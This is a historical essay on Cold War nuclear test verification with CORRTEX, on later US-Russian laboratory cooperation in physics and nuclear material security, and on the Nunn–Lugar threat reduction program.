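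CORRTEX recorders were designed so that they could not register the revealing part of the electromagnetic pulse, and the agreement limited what other instruments could record. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, nevertheless shipped two of his institute's fastest oscilloscopes to Nevada. According to Eilers, they exceeded the agreed limit and could have recorded classified information about the American bomb. Eilers thought Mikhailov had brought them to prove that Soviet technology was good, and said the American team had nothing to match them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker’s Interview*, Hecker remembered Mikhailov showing one off in his trailer, and called the whole effort to take the permitted measurements without giving away secrets "a great intellectual game".

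Security on the ground was much cruder. An orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers in Nevada, and Americans could enter only by invitation. Another fence protected the Soviet cables, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. Each side could search the other's luggage. On 17 July Soviet inspectors opened crates that three Americans had packed at Semipalatinsk and found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock from the test site. One was a government official and two worked for private contractors. American officials called it a misunderstanding, and the State Department did not send the three back. The experiment went ahead on schedule, which suggests that by then both governments badly wanted it to succeed.

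### The two explosions

Los Alamos supplied the bomb for the Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, and Livermore helped run it. Hecker sat in the control room hoping the test would succeed, while Mikhailov and his colleagues watched from the other side. It would have been a huge embarrassment if the bomb had failed to explode in front of them or had exceeded the treaty limit.

The bomb worked, but the American CORRTEX system measured its yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine recount. Taken literally, this reading meant that, according to the method the United States was promoting as the most accurate available, it had violated the treaty in front of Soviet witnesses. The Soviet news agency TASS commented on this with pleasure and added that Soviet seismic stations far from Nevada had measured 140 kilotons. Robinson replied that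 the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it.

He was probably right. The US government claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could give a reading as high as about 182. With the Los Alamos Formula, an error of 40 centimeters in the radius after one millisecond turns 140 kilotons into 163. But American officials had spent years treating Soviet tests that measured slightly over 150 kilotons as likely violations, and by the same reasoning Kearsarge would have been a likely violation too.

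Several weeks after Kearsarge, the two teams exchanged their on-site measurements, which agreed well. They repeated the procedure with the Soviet test, code-named Shagan, on 14 September, and the results agreed again. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) calculates a yield of 113 kilotons for Shagan from seismic waves alone, using calibration curves that seismologists had worked out before the test.

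The White House said that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Two explosions are a small sample for judging accuracy, but they were better evidence that each side could work at the other's test site without either calling off the experiment.

### Was CORRTEX needed?

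Critics of the Reagan administration thought seismologists could already verify the treaty, or could with a little help. Lamb's *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988) and the Office of Technology Assessment give similar figures for what each method could achieve. The ranges in the table cover 95 percent of measurements.

| Method | Uncertainty | Expected range of readings for a 150-kiloton test |
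|---|---|---|
| Seismology as Washington then used it | Factor of 2 | 75 to 300 kilotons |
| Newer seismic methods, without calibration | Factor of about 1.5 | 100 to 225 kilotons |
| Seismology after calibration of the Soviet test site | Factor of 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet test site, official estimate | Factor of 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons |

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than seismology once American analysts had calibrated their seismic measurements for the Soviet site. Calibration means recording the seismic waves from explosions of known yield. The official estimate for CORRTEX was also less reliable than it looked, because it applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock and, according to van der Vink and Paine, rested on four trials in Nevada with the cable in a separate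 hole.

Administration officials also told Congress that CORRTEX measured yield "directly" and seismology did not. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, saw no scientific basis for the distinction. In both methods, an instrument detects a signal that the explosion sends through rock. CORRTEX detects it much closer to the source, but analysts still need to know how the rock behaves.

Van der Vink and Paine argued that the administration chose CORRTEX partly for its limitations. Inspectors can use it only if they know in advance where and when a test will take place, so it cannot detect secret tests or help verify a complete ban. Gaffney, the former Pentagon official, wrote that people in the government who wanted to slow the movement toward a ban saw these limitations as advantages. Unnamed White House officials told *Scientific American* something similar.

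The administration answered publicly that seismic estimates from outside the Soviet Union were too inaccurate for effective verification, and that a cheating government could mask its tests. Robinson said that CORRTEX left little opportunity to conceal a test's yield. The concern about accuracy was fair as long as nobody had calibrated the Soviet site. The concern about masking was much weaker at 150 kilotons, because nearly all specialists agreed that seismologists could monitor explosions above 10 kilotons well even if the other side tried to cheat.

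Administration officials handled the technical criticism poorly. At a House hearing in June 1988, they called the Office of Technology Assessment's study "flawed". The committee asked for technical evidence but received none, and its chairman complained of unsupported charges in a foreword to the published transcript. The administration also told the committee that comparing CORRTEX with seismic stations on Soviet soil would serve no practical purpose, although that was the obvious way to find out which side was right.

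The White House openly opposed a complete test ban. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, it said that the United States must keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library 1988). Officials could sincerely want a better way to check the 150-kiloton limit and also be glad that this work did not lead to a complete ban.

Soviet weapons scientists may have liked CORRTEX for the same reason. They welcomed the proposal for on-site measurements, and van der Vink and Paine speculate that they saw it as a way to deflect domestic pressure to end testing. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had stopped pressing for a ban because it did not want to offend Washington while the two were negotiating other arms agreements. If the speculation is right, the shared professional identity that made the laboratories good partners also gave them a shared interest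 in continued testing, which NRDC and the Academy's seismologists did not have.

The critics' case is strongest against routine use of CORRTEX, which would have put foreign crews at each test site for months at a time for little or no gain in accuracy. Their case against the experiment itself is much weaker. Calibration required explosions of known yield, and many American specialists did not want to rely on the Soviet Union's word for the yields it supplied. A single on-site measurement could confirm them, and the Office of Technology Assessment had itself suggested using CORRTEX for this purpose. Shagan also allowed a direct check on the seismologists' curves. More evidence in their favor came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests in an article Mikhailov had co-written. A station in Norway had recorded one type of seismic wave from four of the more recent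 tests, and its measurements matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

### The 1990 protocols

The negotiators needed twenty months after the Shagan test to turn the experiment into treaty rules. Joe Pilat of Los Alamos recalled that the main obstacles were political questions, such as how far in advance a country had to announce a test and whether foreigners could be present. He said the specialists dealt with the technical problems as colleagues.

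The main problem was the electromagnetic pulse. Specialists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with the Soviet team on "anti-intrusiveness devices", which kept classified information out of the sensing cables. Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent three days on the details in Moscow in October 1990. The governments had set the goal and left the weapons specialists to work out how to measure a bomb without exposing its design.

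The two sides completed the verification protocols in the spring of 1990 and gave each government the method it had wanted. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* summarizes the main rules:

- For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use hydrodynamic measurement and seismic monitoring.
- For any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, the other side could carry out an on-site inspection.
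- Each side had to supply data on the boundaries and geology of its test areas.

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, together with the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. In its resolution, the Senate endorsed both continued testing and negotiations toward a complete ban. The treaty entered into force on 11 December.

American officials had spent much of the decade trying to get CORRTEX used at Soviet tests, but the Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty took effect. Only Moscow used the protocols, on three American tests. Its scientists made their own hydrodynamic measurements at one of them, Junction, in 1992. Hecker said in 2001 that the end of the Cold War had made the treaty "irrelevant" by the time the two countries ratified it.

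### What the participants say it changed

Participants describe the main effect as personal. Mikhailov told Eilers one night that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could picture faces there. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of Chelyabinsk-70, called the experiment "key to all of our future collaborations". He remembered an American at Semipalatinsk saying he could no longer imagine how the two countries could start a war.

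Such memories come mostly from people who went on to build the later programs and had reason to trace them to a good beginning. The scientists' proposals at the time are firmer evidence. In the mess hall in Nevada, Vadim Simonenko of Chelyabinsk-70 tried to persuade Hecker that the two sides should set off nuclear explosions together for unclassified physics research. He and his colleagues took diagrams of possible experiments to Geneva after the tests. When Shaner visited Chelyabinsk-70 in August 1990, his hosts gave him a list of thirteen subjects for joint work, very similar to one the Americans had received in Geneva more than a year earlier. Mikhailov's invitation to Arzamas-16 two months later also came during the treaty talks, while the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the anti-intrusiveness devices.

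Hecker also wanted more contact for its intelligence value. He thought his conversations with Soviet scientists in Nevada "must have been worth millions," and he told the Energy Department in 1990 that Americans would learn a great deal from visiting the Soviet institutes. His laboratory belonged to the government, and its scientists had already worked beside Soviet weapons designers with the approval of both heads of state. That approval covered measuring yields and the treaty talks that followed. The Energy Department showed no interest in letting him go, which Hecker attributed to officials' fear that scientists would get ahead of the diplomats.

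## The American and Russian weapons laboratories after 1991

After Americans visited the closed cities in 1990, the White House's National Security Council demanded a plan for any further contact. John Shaner of Los Alamos wrote one that December, proposing that the laboratory directors exchange visits, agree on topics and then hold technical talks before beginning joint work. Officials in Washington were busy with the Gulf War, and according to Los Alamos Science, the laboratory received no response for about nine months.

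In December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his laboratory directors how to keep Soviet weapons scientists from leaving to work for other countries. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Soviet institutes, and Watkins replied, "Why don't you?" By the end of February 1992, the directors of VNIIEF and VNIITF had visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and Hecker and John Nuckolls of Livermore had visited both Russian institutes.

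### What each side wanted

The Russians told Hecker that they wanted joint projects rather than welfare, because they thought working with Los Alamos would give them credibility with their own government. They were very negative about the International Science and Technology Center, a fund that the United States, the European Union and Japan were setting up to pay weapons scientists for civilian work. On sensitive subjects, they said they would rather share with the Americans than with a wider group of countries.

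During the visit to Chelyabinsk-70, the two sides drew up the list that Hecker took home to Washington. It covered physics experiments, nuclear materials, warhead safety and arms control. The Americans signed it on the condition that it would bind nobody until their government approved it. Watkins approved the physics experiments almost immediately and sent everything else to the committee of agencies that oversaw Nunn–Lugar projects.

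Hecker's *Epilogue* (2016), the closing chapter of the participants' accounts collected in *Doomed to Cooperate*, describes the step from science to security as "a natural evolution". Science before security was also the only order Watkins allowed in 1992. Hecker's main interest from the beginning was plutonium.

Approval came easily on the Russian side. In *Striking a Balance*, which is based partly on interviews with scientists and officials, Talmadge (2005) notes that the Russian state was so weak in 1992 and 1993 that Mikhailov, as minister, could decide such matters himself.

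### Physics first

The first projects were in pulsed power, which means releasing stored energy in a very short, strong burst. Max Fowler and Alexander Pavlovskii had both spent decades using explosives for this purpose. Their generators work roughly as follows:

1. An electric current sets up a magnetic field inside a metal cylinder.
2. Explosives around the cylinder crush it inward within millionths of a second.
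3. The metal conducts electricity so well that most of the field cannot leak out in that time, so the collapsing cylinder squeezes it into a smaller space.

If no field leaks out, its strength multiplied by the area it fills stays the same:

B₁ × r₁² = B₂ × r₂²

B is the strength of the field and r is the radius of the cylinder, before and after the explosion. Crushing the cylinder to a tenth of its radius therefore makes the field a hundred times stronger. A starting field of 160,000 gauss would reach 16 million gauss. That is about what Pavlovskii reported in his 1989 letter to Fowler, and some thirty million times the Earth's field. Real generators strengthen the field less than this because part of it leaks out through the metal.

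Physicists use such fields to study materials and to work on controlled fusion. The subject suited the laboratories because much of it was unclassified but still required expertise in explosives. Steve Younger, who ran the pulsed-power program at Los Alamos, thought nobody could turn a hydrogen bomb designer into a bicycle designer, but that one might move to open research.

In May 1992 Pavlovskii gave Younger a list of proposed topics and asked for comments by the next morning. Younger crossed out large parts of it as sensitive or classified. When he arrived at VNIIEF in June, its director, Vladimir Belugin, told him that "Americans talk, talk, talk but never do anything" and that this would be his last visit unless it produced something. By Friday they had agreed on six topics and promised to run experiments on two of them within the next fiscal year.

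### One contract from start to finish

The Energy Department approved the experiments but did not fund them, and it did not want money from the American weapons budget going to Russia. Hecker paid for them from his laboratory's discretionary research fund. Talmadge explains that each laboratory director controls a fixed percentage of the laboratory's budget for such purposes.

Younger and Shaner still needed a way to send money to a Russian weapons institute without a scandal. Critics in Washington suspected that the scientists would give away secrets, or that the money would end up with the Communist Party. The two men decided to pay only for finished work, so nobody could say that the Russians had taken an advance and spent it on something else. Los Alamos also chose not to track what VNIIEF did with the money.

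Pavlovskii and his colleague Vladimir Chernyshev signed the first two contracts at Los Alamos in October 1992. Los Alamos would pay $100,000 under one contract for a joint test of Chernyshev's largest generator at VNIIEF, and $100,000 plus the Russian team's travel under the other for five of Pavlovskii's generators, to be used in experiments in New Mexico. Both contracts were cheap compared with the almost $300,000 the Americans had spent in 1982 and 1983 copying one of Pavlovskii's designs. Pavlovskii later asked them why they had not just ordered it from him.

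The test at VNIIEF was scheduled for August 1993, but shortly beforehand the Russians said they were not ready. Younger lost his temper and flew over anyway. His hosts took him through many fences to see the generator, a column ten feet tall, while very large technicians surrounded the visitors. During the trip, Belugin told him privately that Moscow was not paying his institute's salaries regularly and that the institute had received no American money.

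Paying on delivery protected Los Alamos from its critics, but it meant VNIIEF had to wait about a year after signing to be paid, at a time when some of its employees could not afford medicine for their children.

The generator worked in September 1993, with American instruments attached and three television crews watching. The next month, eight Russians came to Los Alamos for the second set of experiments. They and their hosts measured how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can withstand before it stops superconducting, and how that limit changes with temperature. These were the first joint experiments inside the Los Alamos fence, and VNIIEF received its money after them.

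In January 1994 Hecker and Belugin signed a master contract, capped at $2 million, which settled the legal terms for all later projects. After that, a new experiment needed only a task order, which could be as short as two pages. Other American laboratories copied the arrangement. By 1996 Los Alamos was sending about $550,000 a year to Russia for physics.

Belugin's complaint had a larger effect in Washington. Younger passed it on to Pete Domenici, the senator from New Mexico, and Congress then provided $35 million for a program to find commercial uses for the work of former Soviet institutes. The money did not arrive until the end of fiscal year 1994, and the program received nothing the following year.

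### Plutonium without an inventory

Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) ranges from fences and guards to measuring how much plutonium is in a can. The Soviet Union was strong on fences and guards. An American government paper of November 1994, released in The Black Vault's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (2020), describes a system built to isolate materials and specialists and to protect against outside threats, often assumed to be American spies or saboteurs.

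Augustson and Phillips (1996), in *Russian-American MPC&A*, explain that the Soviet Union relied on the KGB and the threat of harsh punishment to prevent theft by insiders. After 1991 the KGB was gone and a typical weapons scientist earned $30 to $50 a month. The paper records would not have revealed a theft. Ron Augustson, who led the material-security project at Los Alamos, learned that nobody checked them and that they were not designed for taking inventory. Plants had production targets, so managers set surplus plutonium aside in case they fell short later, and sometimes forgot where they had put it.

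Russian officials were slow to admit any of this. In February 1992 Hecker asked his hosts how they would find out within a couple of hours whether all their plutonium was still there, and got no answer. In June 1994 he asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin first said it could not happen because the consequences would be grave, but after more questions he said, "It's a problem."

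The two governments had been negotiating about the security of nuclear material since early 1992. American agencies had to agree on each position before the State Department sent it, so the two sides managed about one significant exchange every few months. In September 1993 they agreed to improve security at one production line at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The line handled low-enriched uranium, which is useless for bombs, while thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same site got no new protection. Joe Pilat of Los Alamos thought the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible for the stalemate as the American one.

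The one useful result of these talks was that material-security specialists from Los Alamos and VNIIEF met through a government project to build a storage facility and kept talking while the project was stalled. At a seminar in St. Petersburg in October 1992, Mark Mullen of Los Alamos sketched a computerized accounting system on a paper napkin for Sergei Zykov of VNIIEF. By January 1994 the specialists had a plan for joint work but no permission to carry it out.

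Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, gave permission. In April 1994 Congress had criticized him over reported thefts of Russian nuclear material, at a hearing that NRDC's Thomas Cochran helped bring about. When Hecker introduced himself soon afterward, Curtis asked what Hecker wanted to do and then found $2 million for it. Younger telephoned Radi Ilkaev, a senior manager at VNIIEF, who had Moscow's approval after one weekend.

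### The model at Arzamas-16

In June 1994 Hecker's team signed six contracts with VNIIEF in two days. Five covered separate parts of a computerized control system, and the sixth covered combining them into a working model. The program split its money roughly equally among Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment. Russians designed and built the model, and about half of its 39 systems were Russian-made.

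Augustson and Phillips describe how it would handle a container of plutonium:

1. Two material handlers and a security officer identify themselves with a palm reader, a badge and a personal number. If the managers have approved the task, a locked board releases the key to the room.
2. The team scans the container's bar code, weighs the container and checks that its seal is intact.
3. A detector takes a rough measurement of the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the container. The pattern differs from one container to the next, so the computer can compare it with the pattern on file.
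4. The team enters the container's next destination and scans it on the way out, which starts a timer. If the container does not reach the next room in time, an alarm sounds.
5. In the vault the container sits on a tray that registers its weight, and cameras watch for movement.

The old system had relied on employees' fear to prevent theft, while the new one was meant to catch thieves even if they were on the staff.

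The model was running by January 1995. It was meant to persuade the managers of other sites, so it protected no plutonium. In May Mikhailov had it moved to a conference room next to his office in Moscow, where more than a hundred people from nuclear facilities and government agencies saw it in one day. The Lab-to-Lab archive's *Nuclear Materials*, a history kept by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits these showings with winning support across the ministry's sites.

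### Real buildings

The first real security improvements were at the Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow reactor research center outside Mikhailov's ministry. Its Building 116 held enriched uranium in pellets and baseball-sized balls. According to Talmadge, the building's protection was a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman. *US/Russian Laboratory-to-Laboratory MPC&A at the RRC Kurchatov Institute* records that Los Alamos and Sandia began placing contracts there in the summer of 1994 for an accounting system and physical security. Workers cleared the bushes, put up tall fences, sealed the windows and all but one entrance, and installed cameras and heat sensors. The institute demonstrated the result that December.

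In May 1995 Livermore began measuring the enrichment of the uranium itself. Without such measurements, an inventory is only as accurate as the labels on the containers.

At Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, physicists used about eight tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in reactor experiments. Most of it was in small metal-clad disks that a thief could have carried out in a pocket without harm from the radiation. The joint team installed a detector at the entrance that could sense a single disk. At the inner entrance they put a booth that checked each person's identity and weight and locked if anything was wrong. A company founded by former weapons scientists from Arzamas-16 supplied the booth. The staff also began bar-coding tens of thousands of disks, a job they expected to take three years.

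Russian-built equipment gave work to local companies and institutes, and staff could install it in places where no security officer would accept an American device. Some Americans objected that they could not install equipment in these places themselves. Shaner thought it was still better to see a Russian director become enthusiastic about his new system than never to speak to him.

The laboratory program's budget grew from $2 million in 1994 to $15 million in 1995 and $45 million in 1996. The separate program run by the two governments also started to move, after the Energy Department took it over from the Defense Department and brought in laboratory staff to help lead it. Talmadge rates each site by how much weapons-usable material it held:

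| Program | Sites where work had begun | Large holdings | Moderate holdings | Small holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-to-laboratory, by the end of 1996 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Government-to-government, by 1997 | 17 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The comparison slightly favors the laboratories because they worked mainly at defense sites, which hold more material, while the government program concentrated on civilian ones. But Russian negotiators, who had repeatedly refused to discuss weapons-usable material with American officials in the early years, within months allowed the laboratories to work on it.

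### Headquarters takes over

Russian law barred Americans from the most sensitive buildings. In 1995 scientists from both sides worked out a substitute for access, which they called assurances. Russians would install the equipment and then send photographs, videotape, technical reports and signed certificates to show that it was in place and in use. Under this arrangement, work began in those buildings at VNIIEF and VNIITF.

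The scientists wanted to use the same method at Russia's four warhead assembly and dismantlement plants, each holding tons of material. The governments nearly ruined the plan in 1995 by asking for a joint report to Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. American officials insisted that the report include the laboratories' tentative agreements before the Russian scientists had persuaded their superiors to accept them. Moscow struck out the warhead plants, and the scientists didn't get them reinstated until the winter of 1997–98.

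By then the Energy Department had merged the two programs and was pushing laboratory staff out of positions of authority. Its officials did so because they thought the laboratories had chosen sites haphazardly, had sometimes put projects that built trust ahead of those that protected plutonium, and had promoted their own products. They also feared that one bad audit could end the program. A laboratory official told Talmadge that when one laboratory had a problem, all of them were subjected to the remedy.

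The new managers wrote standard rules in 1998 without consulting anyone in Russia, and applied them to projects already under way. In 1999 they demanded physical access to the sensitive buildings, and without it they refused to sign new contracts at VNIIEF, VNIITF and the warhead plants. They kept refusing even after the two governments signed an agreement that October to accept assurances instead of access. Spending passed $170 million in fiscal year 2001, but none of it could pay for new contracts at these six sites, the most sensitive in the Russian weapons complex.

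The managers had some reason for their demand, since a photograph of a detector does not prove that anyone switches it on. But refusing to work at the six sites left the material there less secure than an imperfectly checked system would have. The laboratories kept the same owner throughout these years and ended them with much more money, but they lost the freedom to use their own judgment.

Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked with VNIIEF on pulsed power since the start, made a similar complaint about the scientific projects in 2009, charging that Washington had rebuffed Russian proposals and broken promises to expand the collaboration. For example, the two countries' five weapons laboratories held five workshops on computing between 1992 and 1997. The workshops stopped after an Energy Department official refused to let his office fund them, although computing was one of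 the agreed subjects.

Lindemuth warned that such treatment could make Russia reluctant to cooperate on other nuclear matters and might contribute to a return to nuclear testing. His claim that promises were broken is believable, given what happened at the warhead plants. The warning about testing is speculative, and Lindemuth was not a neutral judge of whether his field deserved more money. Russia's security services were also restricting contact for their own reasons.

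### Spies

Each side suspected the other of spying, with reason. Fowler remembered that he and Pavlovskii enjoyed each other's company while each tried to get information out of the other. Hecker, who had valued the early contacts partly as a source of intelligence, admitted that his side took a long time to get over "the intelligence mode".

In the mid-1990s Russian scientists brought the FSB, the successor to the KGB, into early talks about each project, which gave its officers less reason to veto the project later. Mikhailov, a well-known hawk, could also vouch for the work. He resigned in 1998 amid accusations of corruption, and Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB the same year. More former FSB officers moved into senior posts at the ministry, and the FSB continued to place its own people at the institutes as deputy directors for security. Russian newspapers printed stories of American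 espionage at the joint sites, and Americans who had visited many times now waited six weeks for a visa.

Talmadge thinks the Energy Department made this worse. When the department moved negotiations from scientists to officials, the FSB lost its place in the early planning. The FSB also trusted American officials less than American scientists. The department's demand to enter secret buildings then looked to the FSB like confirmation that the program had been a cover.

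The Russian navy's program also began with the laboratories, through the Kurchatov Institute, but Talmadge finds that it stayed highly effective while the rest declined. Worsening relations between the two countries therefore cannot explain all of the decline elsewhere. Roth (2016) reports in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* that the work eventually reached sites where the navy stored warheads. The navy admitted only a few Americans and made them promise to tell nobody outside the program, including colleagues in Washington and at the laboratories, and they kept the promise.

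### The end of the program

Over twenty years the Energy Department spent roughly $4 billion on securing Russian nuclear material. According to the Lab-to-Lab archive, the program strengthened protection at hundreds of locations holding hundreds of tons of material, and some 10,000 people took training courses. Russian specialists did much of the later work, and the Russian government paid for much of it. Los Alamos and VNIIEF alone also produced more than 400 scientific papers and conference presentations.

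The two governments wanted different things from cooperation, so it shrank for about a decade before it stopped. In 2013 Russia said it considered the work at its own sites essentially complete. After the crisis in Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments refused to let their weapons scientists meet or attend each other's conferences. The United States still offered to cooperate on security but withheld approval for work on science and nuclear energy, which Russia wanted instead of more help with security. Hecker complained that each government treated the other's preferred subject as a favor. In December 2014 Russia formally ended the material-security program.

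Some of the scientists had known each other for more than twenty-five years by then. Their friendships had helped start the work and speed it up, but could not keep it going once their governments withdrew permission. Hecker had planned to edit *Doomed to Cooperate* with Ilkaev and VNIITF's Evgeny Avrorin. In 2015 they told him that political circumstances no longer allowed them to publish a joint book, and they planned a separate Russian edition.

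### Did it avert a disaster?

Hecker (2017) argues that the program succeeded. When the Soviet Union broke up, he recalls, the world feared that its successors would lose control of tens of thousands of weapons and more than a million kilograms of bomb material. In the epilogue, he writes that nearly 25 years later none of the West's fears about the Russian complex had come true. Nobody had stolen or sold a weapon, there had been no serious nuclear accident, and only a little material and know-how had leaked out. He thinks the program worked because it directly involved the people who ran the institutes, who in his view understood the dangers better than anyone.

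The outcome was good, but it is weak evidence for the program's effect, because something else protected most of the material for most of the dangerous period. Augustson and Phillips wrote in 1996 that no known theft had involved enough material for a weapon. At that time, modern controls covered only a handful of buildings. Talmadge found in 2005 that, after thirteen years of work, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union.

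Much of that protection probably came from the Russians themselves. Hecker said in 1996 that he had always thought the danger of scientists leaving for Iraq or Iran was small "because those folks are patriots", and he was still impressed by the double fences around the closed cities. He thought moving weapons scientists into civilian careers through joint physics would have been an unrealistic goal, and did not claim it had happened. Pilat considered the early fears of emigration and theft exaggerated.

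Someone may also have stolen material without anyone noticing. An institute that had lost track of its plutonium could not have detected the loss of a few kilograms. Police did find small amounts of weapons-grade material in Germany and elsewhere in the early 1990s.

Most knowledge of the program comes from people who worked on it. *Doomed to Cooperate* collects accounts from more than a hundred participants, who had good reason to remember their work as important. Matthew Bunn, who had helped shape the early American policy, reviewed the book for *Physics Today* and called it, with what he admitted was slight overstatement, a true story of people working together "to save the world". Talmadge is more of an outsider, but she also relied on interviews with participants, including Hecker, and several officials would speak only anonymously.

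No nuclear superpower has collapsed without such a program, so nobody can compare the outcomes with and without one. The closest available comparison, between the two American programs, supports the narrower claim that scientists with permission and a little money got into important buildings faster than diplomats did. It cannot show how many thefts the new fences and detectors prevented.

The program can be justified without Hecker's larger claim. Anyone who worked at Obninsk in 1993 could have walked out with a plutonium disk in a pocket, and two years later there was a detector at the door. Such changes must have lowered the risk of theft, even if nobody can say by how much. The material-security work cost the United States an average of about $200 million a year over twenty years, which seems reasonable for even a modest reduction in the chance that someone would build a bomb from stolen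 plutonium.

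## Nunn–Lugar threat reduction

The laboratories' work on plutonium was a small part of what the United States paid for in the former Soviet Union. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who proposed it, the Defense Department helped cut up missiles and submarines, protect warheads being moved by train, and destroy nerve agent. Officials negotiated the work and companies did much of it. The United States supplied money and equipment, and Russia and its neighbors gave access to their weapons.

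### The 1991 law

Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed the program in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Congress attached it to *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), a law about conventional forces in Europe. The president could move up to $400 million out of existing Defense Department accounts, and a year later the U.S. Congress doubled the ceiling. Before a country could receive help with destroying weapons, the president had to certify that it was "committed to" six things:

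- investing substantial resources of its own in the work
- forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed
- not reusing material from old warheads in new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including the rights of minorities

The law required the president to certify that a country was committed to six conditions. A commitment is easier to certify than a result, so aid could continue when a country's conduct was mixed. The law also called for using American technology and technicians where feasible, and it allowed the president to ask for repayment in oil or minerals. The amended text of the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* shows that Congress repealed the six conditions in 2007.

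In July 1992 GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* that officials had yet to tie most of the $400 million to specific projects, so money was not the first obstacle.

### Agreements, contractors and audits

On 17 June 1992 Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the umbrella agreement, which set the legal terms for all Defense Department projects in Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) describes the rules other donor countries adopted ten years later, which mirrored the American ones. Under these rules, Russia could not tax the aid, donor countries and their personnel were protected from liability, and donor representatives could visit the work sites and audit the spending.

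Liability mattered because the work involved rocket fuel, nerve agent and nuclear warheads. After a bad accident, claims against a contractor could have exceeded the value of its contract.

The Pentagon then signed a separate agreement with a Russian ministry for each kind of project, and each agreement named the equipment and the maximum cost. *With Courage and Persistence*, an official history (Harahan, 2014), describes an early agreement for the railcars that carried warheads. The Russian military was moving thousands of warheads a year, and General Evgeny Maslin, whose directorate guarded them, thought the warheads were most vulnerable on the railways.

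1. In the summer of 1992, specialists from both countries chose fire detectors, insulation and intrusion sensors for the cars.
2. In August the United States pledged up to $20 million to equip 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars.
3. Russia shipped a cargo car to New Mexico, where technicians at Sandia built a prototype.
4. The prototype went back to Russia in the fall of 1993, and Russian security officers inspected it.
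5. A railcar factory in Tver installed the equipment between January 1994 and April 1996.

The two sides drafted the agreement in two months but took almost four years to finish the cars. Bill Moon, an American project manager, told Harahan that even the agenda for a meeting needed approval from several agencies and the National Security Council. His team rented extra hotel rooms in Moscow for the computers they used to record the talks, and spent two days of each week negotiating the written record.

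On large projects the Pentagon usually hired an American prime contractor, which was responsible for the whole job and hired local firms for parts of it. GAO noted in 1997 that most of the aid took the form of goods and services, so Russian ministries generally received equipment and training instead of cash. The Pentagon's contracting rules also required the recipient to let Americans check that the equipment was working and being used properly. These checks protected the program from accusations in Washington of waste, but they meant that Americans had to keep returning to Russian military sites.

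### What the money bought

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the official totals as of 31 May 2013, just before the umbrella agreement expired. They cover the former Soviet Union and Albania, where the program destroyed a small stock of chemical weapons.

| Weapons | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads "deactivated" | 13,300 | 7,616 |
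| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Chemical agent, metric tons | 39,986 | 4,128 |

The most quoted figure, 7,616 warheads, is also the easiest to misread. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says that destroying the missiles deactivated "up to" that many associated warheads, not that anyone took them apart. The other rows list things that Americans could watch a crew cut up or blow up. Russia had agreed to large cuts under the START treaty on long-range weapons, so some of these missiles would probably have been eliminated eventually without American help.

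Nunn–Lugar's clearest success was outside Russia. According to treaty data, about 3,600 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus when the Soviet Union broke up. All three agreed to give them up, and the Congressional Research Service credits promises of American aid with helping to persuade them.

Woolf (2001) puts the Defense Department program at $300 million to $400 million a year in its first decade. The Congressional Research Service's figures, published in November 2015, allow a rough breakdown of the main weapons projects:

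| Purpose | Fiscal years | Approximate funding |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating missiles, launchers, bombers and submarines | 1993–2015 | $2.4 billion |
| Destroying Russian chemical weapons | to 2014 | $1 billion |
| Securing warhead storage sites | 1995–2011 | $840 million |
| Storing material from dismantled warheads | 1992–2001 | $480 million |
| Protecting warheads in transit | 1992–2011 | $410 million |

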